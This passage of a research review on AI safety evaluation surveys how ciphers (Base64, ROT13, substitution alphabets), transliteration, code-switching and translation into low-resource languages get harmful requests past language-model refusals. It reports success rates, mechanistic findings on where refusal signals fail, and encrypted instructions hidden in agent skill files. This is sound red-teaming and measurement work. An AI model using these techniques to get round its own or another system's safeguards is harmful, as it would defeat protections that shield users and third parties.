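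Transliteration gave rates near zero for French, Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic, and Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on script. The Gaelic result is hard to believe because the language already uses the Latin alphabet. Converting it to Latin letters should change little beyond the accents, yet Qwen's rate fell from 90% to 0%. A processing fault seems more likely than a safety effect. It is also puzzling that Aya reportedly mostly complied in 95% of the Tier 4 combinations, although transliteration alone gave 0% in two of the five languages.

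The success rate of code-switching varied least between tiers. In Tier 4, requests with Zulu words succeeded 85% of the time in Llama and 62% in Aya, while those with Guaraní words succeeded 46% and 42% of the time, respectively. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that mixed text disrupts how a model identifies the language, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the model can't process the harmful words, which are the only ones not in English, and the rest of the sentence is too harmless to trigger a refusal.

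### A cipher in three small models

Frank traced the harm signal through the layers of models given requests in cipher. In Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, the experiments point to a "gate" partway through the model. The gate is an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) that responds to sensitive content and starts the refusal, and later heads amplify its signal. It is in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B and layer 13 of Phi-4-mini. A harm signal therefore has to form early enough for the gate to respond to it.

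The cipher was a random substitution alphabet, and the prompt included worked examples to teach it to the model. Phi and Gemma received 120 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one. Qwen received 120 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, paired with similar questions about other countries, so its results concern censorship more than harm. Under the cipher, the detection signal fell by 88% in Phi, 70% in Gemma and 66% in Qwen, where it ended well below the average for harmless questions in plain text. In most replies, the models decoded the text or treated it as a puzzle. They did not refuse, but they mostly did not give harmful answers either.

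For Qwen, Frank also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had to answer at that point. With plain text, words that open a refusal appeared at layer 24 and reached 17% near the last layer. Under the cipher they stayed below 2% at every layer, so the model doesn't seem to have started a refusal and then dropped it. But 17% is a low baseline, because Qwen answers most of these political questions even in plain text. The fall would mean more in a model that usually refused.

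To test whether the later stages still worked, Frank recorded the gate's activation on the plain request and inserted it while the model processed the enciphered version. Phi-4-mini's refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120, so its later stages could still produce a refusal under the cipher in about half the cases when given the right input. The same intervention produced no refusals in Qwen, even with ten heads restored together. Neither result is firm, because the counts come from a conservative automated rule. It identified 9 refusals among Qwen's 120 plain-text replies, while two human raters identified 22 and 44.

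In Phi-4-mini, the failure occurs at or before the gate, and the evidence from the gate layer points to a failure to detect the harmful request. Deeper in the model, however, in layers 24 to 29, the signal for enciphered harmful requests rose above the level for harmless ones. Frank leaves open whether the model partly decodes the request too late for the gate to use, or whether the late signal only reflects cipher processing. Smaller tests of Base64 and of a substitution with Chinese characters showed a similar weakening in Qwen, but on only eight prompts.

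### Whether languages share a refusal direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated the refusal direction separately in several of 14 languages and found the results close to parallel. If each language had its own direction, safety training in English would do little for the others. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut its rate of harmful compliance to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba the rate fell only from 58% to 28%. The weakness in other languages was in separating harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two formed much clearer clusters in English than in German, Thai or Chinese.

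Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on Qwen2.5 14B with three more low-resource languages.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Separation of harmful and harmless | Answered after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
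| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

The separation score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, more distinct clusters. Belarusian, which is close to Russian, behaved much like English. The directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own. When a model almost never refuses in Bashkir, researchers have little from which to calculate a refusal direction, so these may be noisy estimates. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one at the layer used for the comparison but came closer to it several layers later.

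Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more negative conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English direction reappears when a harmful request arrives in another language:

retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

r_en is the English difference of means and r_L is the same difference calculated in language L. In the invented example, language A would retain 25% and language B nothing. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language retained less than 10%, and six had negative values for literal translations. Rewriting the requests to suit local culture made little difference to this. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at 27%.

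Much of the conflict between these papers comes from the languages they cover. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to languages in which the model already refuses reliably, while Oppong and colleagues chose languages in which it doesn't. The English direction can still have an effect in the second group, since adding it more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik. Harmful requests in those languages don't move the activations far enough along it on their own.

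The low retained shares are also compatible with the high probe scores in Minionese. Ifebi and colleagues trained a probe on each language, while Oppong and colleagues measured everything against English, so the first method can clearly detect harm in a language even when the second mostly misses it. Oppong and colleagues found at least one clear triggering failure, in which Mistral understood a harmful request in Swahili and complied in coherent Swahili. They also found that the models understood Twi and Amharic poorly, so the low figures for those languages probably include detection failures.

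Two studies disagree about Swahili in Llama. It was the best case for transfer in Oppong and colleagues' results, but Ifebi and colleagues found almost no separation along the main refusal direction for Swahili in any of their models, including Llama. The two groups used different requests, and one calculated the direction from harmful and harmless requests while the other used refused and answered ones. A result that depends this much on method isn't a good basis for ranking languages by risk.

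In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied individual weights instead of directions. They searched the attention layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B for "safety neurons", which matter for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones, and found that the models were safer in languages that shared more of these neurons with English. The link seems causal, because disabling the shared neurons reduced safety in the other languages, while disabling the same number of random neurons barely did.

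They then trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the model, on safe answers translated into several languages. Llama's average attack success rate on two multilingual tests fell from about 30% to 0.2% and 2.2%. Most of that gain came from the translated examples, since training randomly chosen neurons on the same data lowered the rates to 5.2% and 13.1%. In Qwen3-8B, however, most of the gain came from the choice of neurons. Training on English data alone was unreliable, and on one test it raised Gemma 2 9B's rate from 8% to 43%.

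When Zhang, Xie and colleagues left Bengali out of safety training, the success rate of Bengali attacks on Llama still fell, from 66% to 13% on one test and from 73% to 15% on the other. Safety training in some languages can therefore carry over to one that was left out. But Bengali has far more training text than Twi or Bashkir, and nobody has shown the same effect for a language that the model can barely read.

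### From small open models to frontier ones

The general mechanism probably carries over to larger models, but the details may not. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction at every size they tested, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, though only in English. Frank compared four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same families, and in every pair the most influential head had less effect in the larger model. A frontier model may have no single gate whose activation a researcher could usefully restore.

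The list of vulnerable languages is the finding least likely to apply to other models. A model that reads Zulu well should also detect harm in Zulu, but detecting it could still fail to trigger a refusal, as happened with the small models in Tier 3. Better comprehension would then lead to harmful answers where the model previously misunderstood the request, as it did for GPT-4 with Base64.

None of these experiments covers reasoning models, which can write out the decoded request before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did with ROT13. Frank's gate fails because no usable signal is present when the model first reads the cipher. Writing out the decoded request gives the gate, or whatever does its job in a larger model, another chance to work, this time on plain text. Developers can test whether that is enough by comparing their own models' probe scores, projections and refusals before and after the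 decoded text appears.

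## Whether the ability to decode predicts vulnerability

A model can't knowingly help with a harmful request written in a cipher it can't read. But testers can't rank ciphers by risk from how well a model decodes harmless text in them, because the evidence shows that the share of harmful requests a model refuses varies widely among the forms it can read.

### Splitting the success rate

Let D mean that the model recovers the full request and H that it gives a harmful answer. The attack success rate is then

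P(H) = P(D) × P(H | D) + P(not D) × P(H | not D)

P(D) is the decoding rate, and P(H | D) is the share of decoded requests that get a harmful answer. Their product corresponds to u × (1 − r) in the discussion of distance from ordinary language. The second product covers requests that the model did not fully decode. It would be zero if harmful answers required full decoding, but a model can miss a word and still understand the request, or guess the topic from plain text around the cipher. A judge can also mark an answer as harmful when it has little to do with the original request.

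The ability to decode a prompt can make a model more vulnerable, but does not always do so. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to Base64 prompts because it could read them, while in OpenAI's example o1 read a ROT13 prompt and refused.

Most papers report only two totals for each cipher, the decoding rate d and the success rate a. These don't determine P(H | D), because they don't show whether the decoded requests were the ones that got harmful answers. They do set limits:

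(a − (1 − d)) / d ≤ P(H | D) ≤ a / d

The lower limit assumes that every undecoded request received a harmful answer, and the upper limit assumes that none did. If the formula gives a value below 0, the limit is 0, and if it gives a value above 1, the limit is 1.

### Eight ciphers and four models

*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both totals for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. It used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with an added sentence to nudge the model towards a harmful answer, and GPT-4o mini labelled the replies as safe or unsafe.

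The keyboard shift replaces each letter with its right-hand neighbour on the keyboard, so "cat" becomes "vsy". Reversing each word turns "cat" into "tac". The letter grid replaces each letter with its coordinates in a grid. Word substitution replaces whole words and lists the replacements in the prompt. Each cell below gives the percentage of requests decoded, then the percentage answered harmfully.

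| Cipher | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | 92 / 24 | 92 / 48 | 72 / 44 | 6 / 72 |
| Base64 | 100 / 10 | 86 / 46 | 78 / 44 | 0 / 16 |
| ROT13 | 98 / 24 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 6 |
| Keyboard shift | 6 / 16 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 24 |
| Upside-down letters | 72 / 30 | 2 / 22 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
| Reversed words | 94 / 40 | 8 / 66 | 14 / 32 | 2 / 32 |
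| Letter grid | 42 / 36 | 0 / 10 | 2 / 8 | 0 / 14 |
| Word substitution | 98 / 40 | 92 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 90 / 88 |
| No cipher, added sentence only | – / 0 | – / 8 | – / 48 | – / 66 |

GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request and answered 10% of them harmfully. Gemini decoded only 86% of the requests but answered 46% of the full set harmfully. By the limits above, Gemini gave harmful answers to between 37% and 53% of the requests it decoded, and even 37% is well above GPT-4o's 10%.

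The correlation between decoding and success across the eight ciphers, on a scale from −1 to 1, is about 0.17 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for Gemini. It is 0.89 for the larger Llama and 0.77 for the smaller one. (These figures leave out a ninth method, which draws some of the words as pictures made of characters and which the models almost never decoded.)

GPT-4o's correlation is low partly because it decoded most of the ciphers about equally well. It decoded five of the eight at least 92% of the time, yet its success rate on those five ranged from 10% to 40%, and nearly all of that variation must come from the second factor. Gemini decoded each cipher either at least 86% of the time or almost never, so its decoding rates varied enough to allow a much stronger correlation.

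Familiarity with a code may also weaken the link between decoding ability and vulnerability. Models read well-known codes best, but developers are also most likely to have included those codes in safety training. Handa and colleagues explain GPT-4o's results this way. Attacks on the model succeeded 10% to 24% of the time with Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak, and 40% of the time with reversed words and word substitution, although it decoded both groups about equally well.

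It is plausible that developers added Base64 to safety training, but Handa and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data. They point to a decline since earlier studies, but GPT-4's rate under Base64 was already as low as 9% in 2023, when Wei and colleagues encoded only the request. If developers did add Base64, it also seems to have done little to protect Gemini.

Decoding ability seems to be an even weaker predictor when comparing models instead of ciphers. Averaged over the eight ciphers, the decoding rate ranged from 12% for the smaller Llama to 75% for GPT-4o, but the attack success rate was between 27% and 33% for all four models. Under word substitution, which every model decoded at least 82% of the time, attack success ranged from 40% to 88%.

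### Problems with the comparison

The added sentence accounts for much of the attacks' success on the Llama models. When it was added to plain English requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 66% of them, and six of the eight ciphers lowered that rate. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers in the same control, and every cipher raised its rate. Compared with this control, word substitution raised the rate by 40 percentage points for GPT-4o, 58 for Gemini, 6 for the larger Llama and 22 for the smaller one. Ranking the models by this increase gives a different order from ranking them by raw success rate.

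The sentence may also have revealed the topic. Handa and colleagues had it written to emphasise the unsafe part of each request, and a model that saw it in plain text could respond to it without reading the cipher. That might explain why Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 16% of the Base64 requests even though it decoded none of them. Orgad and colleagues also found that this model can't decode Base64.

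With only fifty requests, the error bars are wide. GPT-4o's 10% under Base64 is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 21%, and its 40% under word substitution is consistent with about 28% to 54%. The difference between 10% and 40% is probably real, but the difference between 24% and 40% could be due to chance.

The correlations are even weaker evidence, because each is based on eight data points. The standard 95% intervals, −0.61 to 0.78 for GPT-4o and −0.06 to 0.93 for Gemini, overlap substantially. Dropping a single cipher can also change a correlation considerably. GPT-4o's falls to −0.33 without the keyboard shift, and Gemini's rises to 0.94 without reversed words.

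Gemini's result for reversed words also shows a problem with counting only exact decoding. The model decoded 4 of the 50 requests and gave 33 harmful answers, so at least 29 of those answers went to requests it had not decoded exactly. Given only these two totals, P(H | D) could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Handa and colleagues read some of the replies and found that models often rebuilt part of a sentence and inferred the rest. A decoding with one wrong letter fails an exact match, even though the request is usually still clear.

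### What models decode well

Models decode best when the original text is predictable and the code is familiar. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the original was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. Models are trained to predict the next word, so when the original text is likely, they can fill gaps in their decoding with good guesses.

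Handa and colleagues found the same pattern with CipherBench, their set of harmless sentences in ten ciphers. They made a second version by replacing every character in the sentences with a random one, so that a model could still decode the text by the same rule but could no longer guess it. The average decoding rate of GPT-4o and Gemini fell by 22.75 percentage points, from about 42% to 19% judging by the paper's other figures. Across both versions, the two models decoded 45% of the texts in common codes, 25% in uncommon ones and 16% in ciphers that the researchers considered new.

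*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) reports a larger test, with 501 texts under each of nine methods. The results help separate familiarity from two other explanations, the complexity of the rule and the number of tokens.

| Method | Tokens, relative to plain text | GPT-4o, exact | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
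| Caesar cipher, shift of 3 | 2.5 times | 66% | 98% |
| Atbash | 2.4 times | 12% | 92% |
| Morse code | 6.9 times | 81% | 96% |
| Bacon's cipher | 7.9 times | 0% | 0% |

Atbash reverses the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "xzg". It is as simple as the Caesar cipher and uses about as many tokens, but GPT-4o did far worse on it. Both models decoded Morse code well, although it uses nearly as many tokens as Bacon's cipher. This fits the earlier finding that models mainly decode encodings that occur in pretraining text, although Maskey and colleagues didn't measure how often each method occurs there.

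A model that writes out intermediate steps depends less on familiarity with a code, because it can apply the rule letter by letter. When the prompt included one worked example of each method, OpenAI's o4-mini decoded 88% of the Atbash texts and GPT-4o only 17%. o4-mini decoded none of the texts in Bacon's cipher, but it may have reached the token limit, since the test limited replies to 1,536 tokens and the enciphered texts averaged 760.

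Decoding accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Across all nine methods, GPT-4o exactly decoded 34% of famous quotations but 16% of social media posts. A tester who measures decoding on familiar text such as proverbs will therefore overestimate how well the model decodes an unusual request. AdvBench requests may also be easier to decode, because they have been public since 2023 and a model may recognise one from a few words.

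Scores like these go out of date quickly. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), five models broke between 65% and 86% of 49 cryptographic schemes with publicly known weaknesses. Breaking a scheme with software tools is a different skill from reading an enciphered request, but these results make a 2024 failure on the keyboard shift a poor guide to what a current model can decode.

### Measuring both factors on the same requests

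Estimating P(H | D) directly requires knowing which requests the model understood. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, 2024) labelled this by hand for eight models given word-substitution prompts. When the whole prompt came in one message, 21.0% of all requests succeeded, compared with 28.7% of those the model had understood. The share of requests understood ranged from 25% for GPT-3.5 to 93.5% for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B.

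In some of these tests the prompt also asked for the reply in a Caesar cipher. This barely changed the overall success rate, which was 20.2% with the enciphered reply and 21.7% without it. Among requests the models understood, however, the rate was 38.6% with it and 22.9% without it. Dividing each overall rate by the rate among understood requests suggests that the models understood only about half the requests when they had to encipher the reply and nearly all when they didn't. Enciphering the reply seems to have made models misunderstand requests more often and refuse less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

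The labels are imperfect, though. Gibbs and colleagues counted every refusal as understood, even if the model was only reacting to the strange format, which lowers the rate among understood requests. They also counted incomprehensible replies as not understood, but some models may have understood the request and then made mistakes writing their reply in the Caesar cipher.

In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, Chen, Chen and Yu (October 2026) measured decoding and compliance separately in current models. They hid instructions written in a Caesar cipher inside "skills", the files that tell an AI agent how to do a particular job. In 139 cases per model, they recorded whether the agent recovered the full instruction and whether it then carried it out.

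| Model | Recovered | Carried out, if recovered | Carried out, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 84.2% | 56.4% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.4% | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4% | 33.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.2% | 59.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.8% | 44.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.9% | 44.4% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1% | 33.3% | 5.0% |

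The last column is the product of the other two, because Chen and colleagues counted a success only after full recovery. Across the eight models, the correlation between the first two columns is about −0.1. Muse-Glimmer and Qwen recovered the instruction almost equally often, but Muse-Glimmer was nearly eight times as likely to carry it out.

These rates don't transfer directly to harmful requests from users. An agent that finds an instruction in a file has to decide whether the text has any authority, while a model given a harmful request has to decide whether to help the person asking. In both cases, though, the model makes a separate decision after decoding the text, and the decoding rate is a poor predictor of what it decides.

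The recovery rates also don't measure decoding ability. GPT-6 Sol recovered only 25.9% of the instructions, but it tried to decode just 33.1%. In a more complex version that added real encryption and a decryption script, it tried in 97.8% of cases and recovered 94.2%. The first recovery rate seems to be low because the model didn't try to decode most of the instructions.

### Reasoning models

A model that writes out the decoded request as it reasons can use it to answer or to refuse. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, report attack success rates for six single transforms, including Base64, ROT13 and translation into Arabic. The rates ranged from 0% to 16% for o4-mini, 0% to 2.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% to 56% for DeepSeek-R1. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning alone doesn't produce refusals.

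In Maskey and colleagues' decoding benchmark, o4-mini decoded 90% of the texts in the Caesar cipher. When Nguyen and colleagues sent it harmful requests in a Caesar cipher, it gave harmful answers to 7.2% of them. The comparison is rough because the texts and prompts differ, but failure to read the cipher is unlikely to explain such a low rate.

More complex encodings gave a different result. As Nguyen and colleagues increased the complexity, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded fewer requests, but the attack success rate rose before it fell. With reasoning switched on, the rate peaked at a higher level of complexity and exceeded 65%. This pattern is consistent with refusals weakening before comprehension does. But the prompts also contained a framing designed to override safety instructions, so the ciphers don't account for the whole rate.

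*MetaCipher* (2025) reports a similar trade-off across 12 models and 21 ciphers, with models tending to refuse requests in the simplest ciphers and misread those in the most complicated. Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust reasoning model, 45% of the requests succeeded in at least one of the 21 ciphers. This doesn't mean any one cipher was reliable, because a success rate of about 3% per cipher would produce the same figure if the attempts were independent.

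Decoding also affects how useful a harmful answer is. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding success and task precision in three Claude models.

### When a low success rate means nothing

A success rate near zero is evidence of reliable refusal only if the model could read the requests. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested a training method meant to give models several independent ways to refuse. Before training, none of their five models gave a harmful answer to any request in ROT13, and the highest rate under Base64 was 1.5%. After training, the rates were still at or near zero, and Coalson and Hong describe the trained models as robust to these encodings.

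Coalson and Hong don't report whether their five models could decode either encoding. One of the five was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B. Orgad and colleagues used the same model and dropped their ROT13 results because none of their three models could decode it. For Qwen at least, the ROT13 figure is a floor effect, meaning that the measure was already too low to show any improvement. Removing the vowels from the requests was more informative, but the average rate started at 3.5% and fell to 0.1%, which also leaves little room to measure an improvement. Coalson and Hong's main results come from other attacks, so this problem affects only their conclusions about encodings.

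The two papers also report different results for Base64 in this model. Coalson and Hong found that 1.5% of its answers were harmful, while Orgad and colleagues gave 20.9% of its answers a harm score above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used different requests and scoring methods, and the published rates don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. Decoding rates for both sets of requests would at least have shown whether the model decoded one set more often than the other.

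Even a large sample may provide little evidence about P(H | D), the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a request it can decode. If a model gives no harmful answers to 200 requests, the true success rate is probably below about 1.5%. But if it could decode only 10 of them, only those 10 provide evidence about P(H | D), which could still be as high as 26%. If it decoded none, the test provides no information about P(H | D).

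### What a decoding check should contain

Testers should check decoding ability in a separate pass where the model only has to write out the original text. This pass should use the same model version, system prompt, worked examples and reasoning budget as the safety test, because each can change what the model can decode. GPT-6 Sol's results show why testers shouldn't infer this ability from what the model decodes during another task.

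A model may refuse to write out a harmful request, which makes it hard to test whether the model can decode it. The tester can pair each request with a harmless text of similar length, vocabulary and structure, newly written so that the model can't recall it. If the model decodes the harmless text but refuses to write out the harmful one, it can probably read both. The evidence is stronger if the refusal names the subject of the request and no unencoded text revealed it.

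Scoring should combine exact matches with a measure of partial recovery. Maskey and colleagues used a similarity score based on the number of single-character edits, where 1 is a perfect match. Wrong guesses scored about 0.19, so a tester needs to measure how wrong guesses score before treating a low score as partial understanding. A high score can also be misleading. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded "Success is the sum of small efforts" as "uvwxyz is the sum of small efforts", which scored 0.83 even though the subject of the sentence was missing. The tester should also check whether the model recovered the words that carry the meaning.

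Some controls would catch misleading results on a decoding test. Encoding improbable or random text shows how much the model is guessing. Giving the same instructions with plain text shows whether the wording of the prompt, rather than the cipher, causes failures. The scoring should also detect replies that merely repeat the encoded text, which could otherwise be counted as attempts at decoding.

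When the check fails, researchers should report that it failed. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for two guard models. They calibrated a floor using encodings that the guard's underlying model never decoded. If a reading didn't clear the floor, they recorded the encoding as "unmeasured" instead of concluding that the guard had failed to decode it.

Finally, the tester should report decoding and answers together for each request, not as two separate totals. In the invented cipher test from the start, excluding the misunderstandings gave 30 harmful answers out of 120, or 25%, assuming the model had understood all 90 requests it refused. Suppose a decoding check shows that it could read all 30 requests it answered but only 40 of those it refused. The rate among decoded requests is then 30 out of 70, or 43%, and the other 50 refusals were reactions to text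 the model couldn't read. The tester should compare the 43% with the plain-English rate for the same 70 requests, because the requests a model can decode may be shorter or simpler than the rest, and the model may refuse them at a different rate even in plain English.

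## Translation into low-resource languages

Unlike a cipher, which makes a text unreadable to most people, a translation makes it readable to speakers of another language. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put the number of low-resource language speakers at about 1.2 billion. A developer could train a model to refuse everything written in ROT13 and inconvenience very few users. Doing the same for Zulu would shut out ordinary speakers, so a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Zulu, as it does in English.

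Translation can also change the meaning of a request before the model receives it. Base64 preserves every character, but a translator might mistake a financial "bank" for the side of a river. The model could then understand the translated question and answer it well without answering the original. Most tests in low-resource languages have three steps where the meaning can change. A person or program translates the English request, the model reads it and replies, and a program translates the reply back into English for scoring. If the final text is unrelated to the original request, the error could have occurred at any of these steps.

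### The first results

In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and had people label each reply as harmful, refused or unclear. The last column below leaves out the unclear replies.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful, unclear replies excluded |
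|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14.1% |
| Guaraní | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86.2% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 48.8% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 75.6% |

GPT-4 gave harmful answers most often in Zulu, but it refused least often in Hmong, where two-thirds of its replies were unclear. Some of the unclear replies repeated a phrase over and over or only translated the request into English. In others, GPT-4 explained a single alarming word or misread a request for a computer script as one about a stage play. Yong and colleagues did not determine whether Google's translations or GPT-4's weak command of the languages caused these replies.

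The paper is best known for a success rate of 79%, which counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the four low-resource languages. The average for a single language was 35%. The combined rate is close to the 84% expected if success in each language were independent of success in the others, so a request that failed in one language often worked in another. The combined rate applies to someone who tries all four languages, while the average is closer to the success rate of a single attempt.

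The same version of GPT-4 refused 99.6% of requests in a Base64 attack, and Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against this attack. They attribute the translation results to mismatched generalization, since GPT-4 could write coherent harmful answers in languages that its safety training had evidently not covered.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published a similar study, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, the same month. They collected 315 English requests, 300 of them from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. The resulting dataset, MultiJail, is still widely used. They counted a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They machine-translated the models' replies into English and used GPT-4 to judge them.

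The experiments covered two settings. In the unintentional setting, the model receives only the translated request, as it might from someone who normally writes in that language. In the intentional setting, it also receives an English role-play instruction meant to override its safety training. The table gives the share of harmful answers in the unintentional setting.

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Any of the nine languages |
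|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 27.3% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to receive harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that result depends heavily on Bengali, where 28.3% of answers were harmful. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, must have averaged about 8%, which is below the medium-resource average. Bengali is also an odd example of a low-resource language, since it has 285 million native speakers, and Yong and colleagues put it in their middle group. The two studies found similar rates of harmful answers from GPT-4 in Bengali, 12.7% in one and 13.3% in the other.

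In the intentional setting, an average of 80.9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses and 40.7% of GPT-4's were harmful across the nine languages. The same instruction with English requests produced rates of 72.1% and 28.3%, so most of the effect came from the instruction. The rates differed little between high- and low-resource languages. When Deng and colleagues translated the instruction too, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average fell to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They attribute this to the model no longer fully understanding the instruction.

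Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 examples in ten languages, which the model itself had written and translated from a few English seeds. Harmful answers in the unintentional setting fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. This was a better result than Shen and colleagues got from translated alignment data, though GPT-3.5 Turbo already had safety training and their Llama 2 did not. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on general tests declined as the share of safety examples in the training data rose.

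### Harmful answers and failed answers since 2023

Translation alone now seems to jailbreak commercial models less often. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 MultiJail requests to seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu (about eight requests) and 13.0% in Swahili (about six). Across the models, the choice of language affected how many replies were irrelevant or nonsensical but had no statistically significant effect on how many were harmful.

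The decline since 2023 is smaller than some comparisons suggest. Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% that they attribute to Deng and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili. That figure must come from the intentional setting, because the averages above imply a rate of at most 16.5% for Swahili in the unintentional setting.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar comparison. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 prompts in English. When the same prompts were translated into five other languages, 35 of the 375 responses were unsafe, or 9.3%. The paper contrasts this with Yong and colleagues' 79%, but that rate counts a prompt as a success if it works in at least one language. Counted the same way, Llama's rate is between 11% and 47%, depending on how often the unsafe responses in different languages came from the same prompts.

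A small guard model labelled these responses, and it may miss harm in languages such as Yoruba. The gap between English and the other languages, which Ifebi and colleagues also found, could therefore be larger than measured.

*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in African languages, counts answers that misunderstand the request separately, as "deflected". Switching from English to an African language raised the attack success rate for some models and left it unchanged or lowered it for others, while the deflection rate rose sharply for most models. Among the languages written in Latin letters, those with more training data had lower rates of both harmful and deflected answers, and Swahili had consistently low rates.

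*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a clearer loss of safety. It tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, using human labels for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Most models refused less often and gave more harmful answers in the two African languages. In Yoruba, however, poor comprehension limited the models more than their safety training did, and much of what looked like safety was a failure to engage with the prompt. Oppong and colleagues found a similar contrast between languages, with Qwen2.5 often switching languages when prompted in Twi or Hausa but remaining steadier in Swahili.

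For languages with more data, the gap in safeguards relative to English appears to be modest. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relies on human annotation, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the difference varied by type of harm.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

An attack success rate of 10% in Javanese could reflect an unsafe model, unusually difficult requests, a language that every model handles badly, or a few bad translations. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They ran the MultiJail requests, in English and the nine translations, on 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They tested most models at several sampling settings, for a total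 of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses. In a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator on whether the response was safe in 93% of cases, and with another in 97%.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the model is the student, a request is the question, and a safe response is the correct answer:

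P(safe) = σ( α · [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

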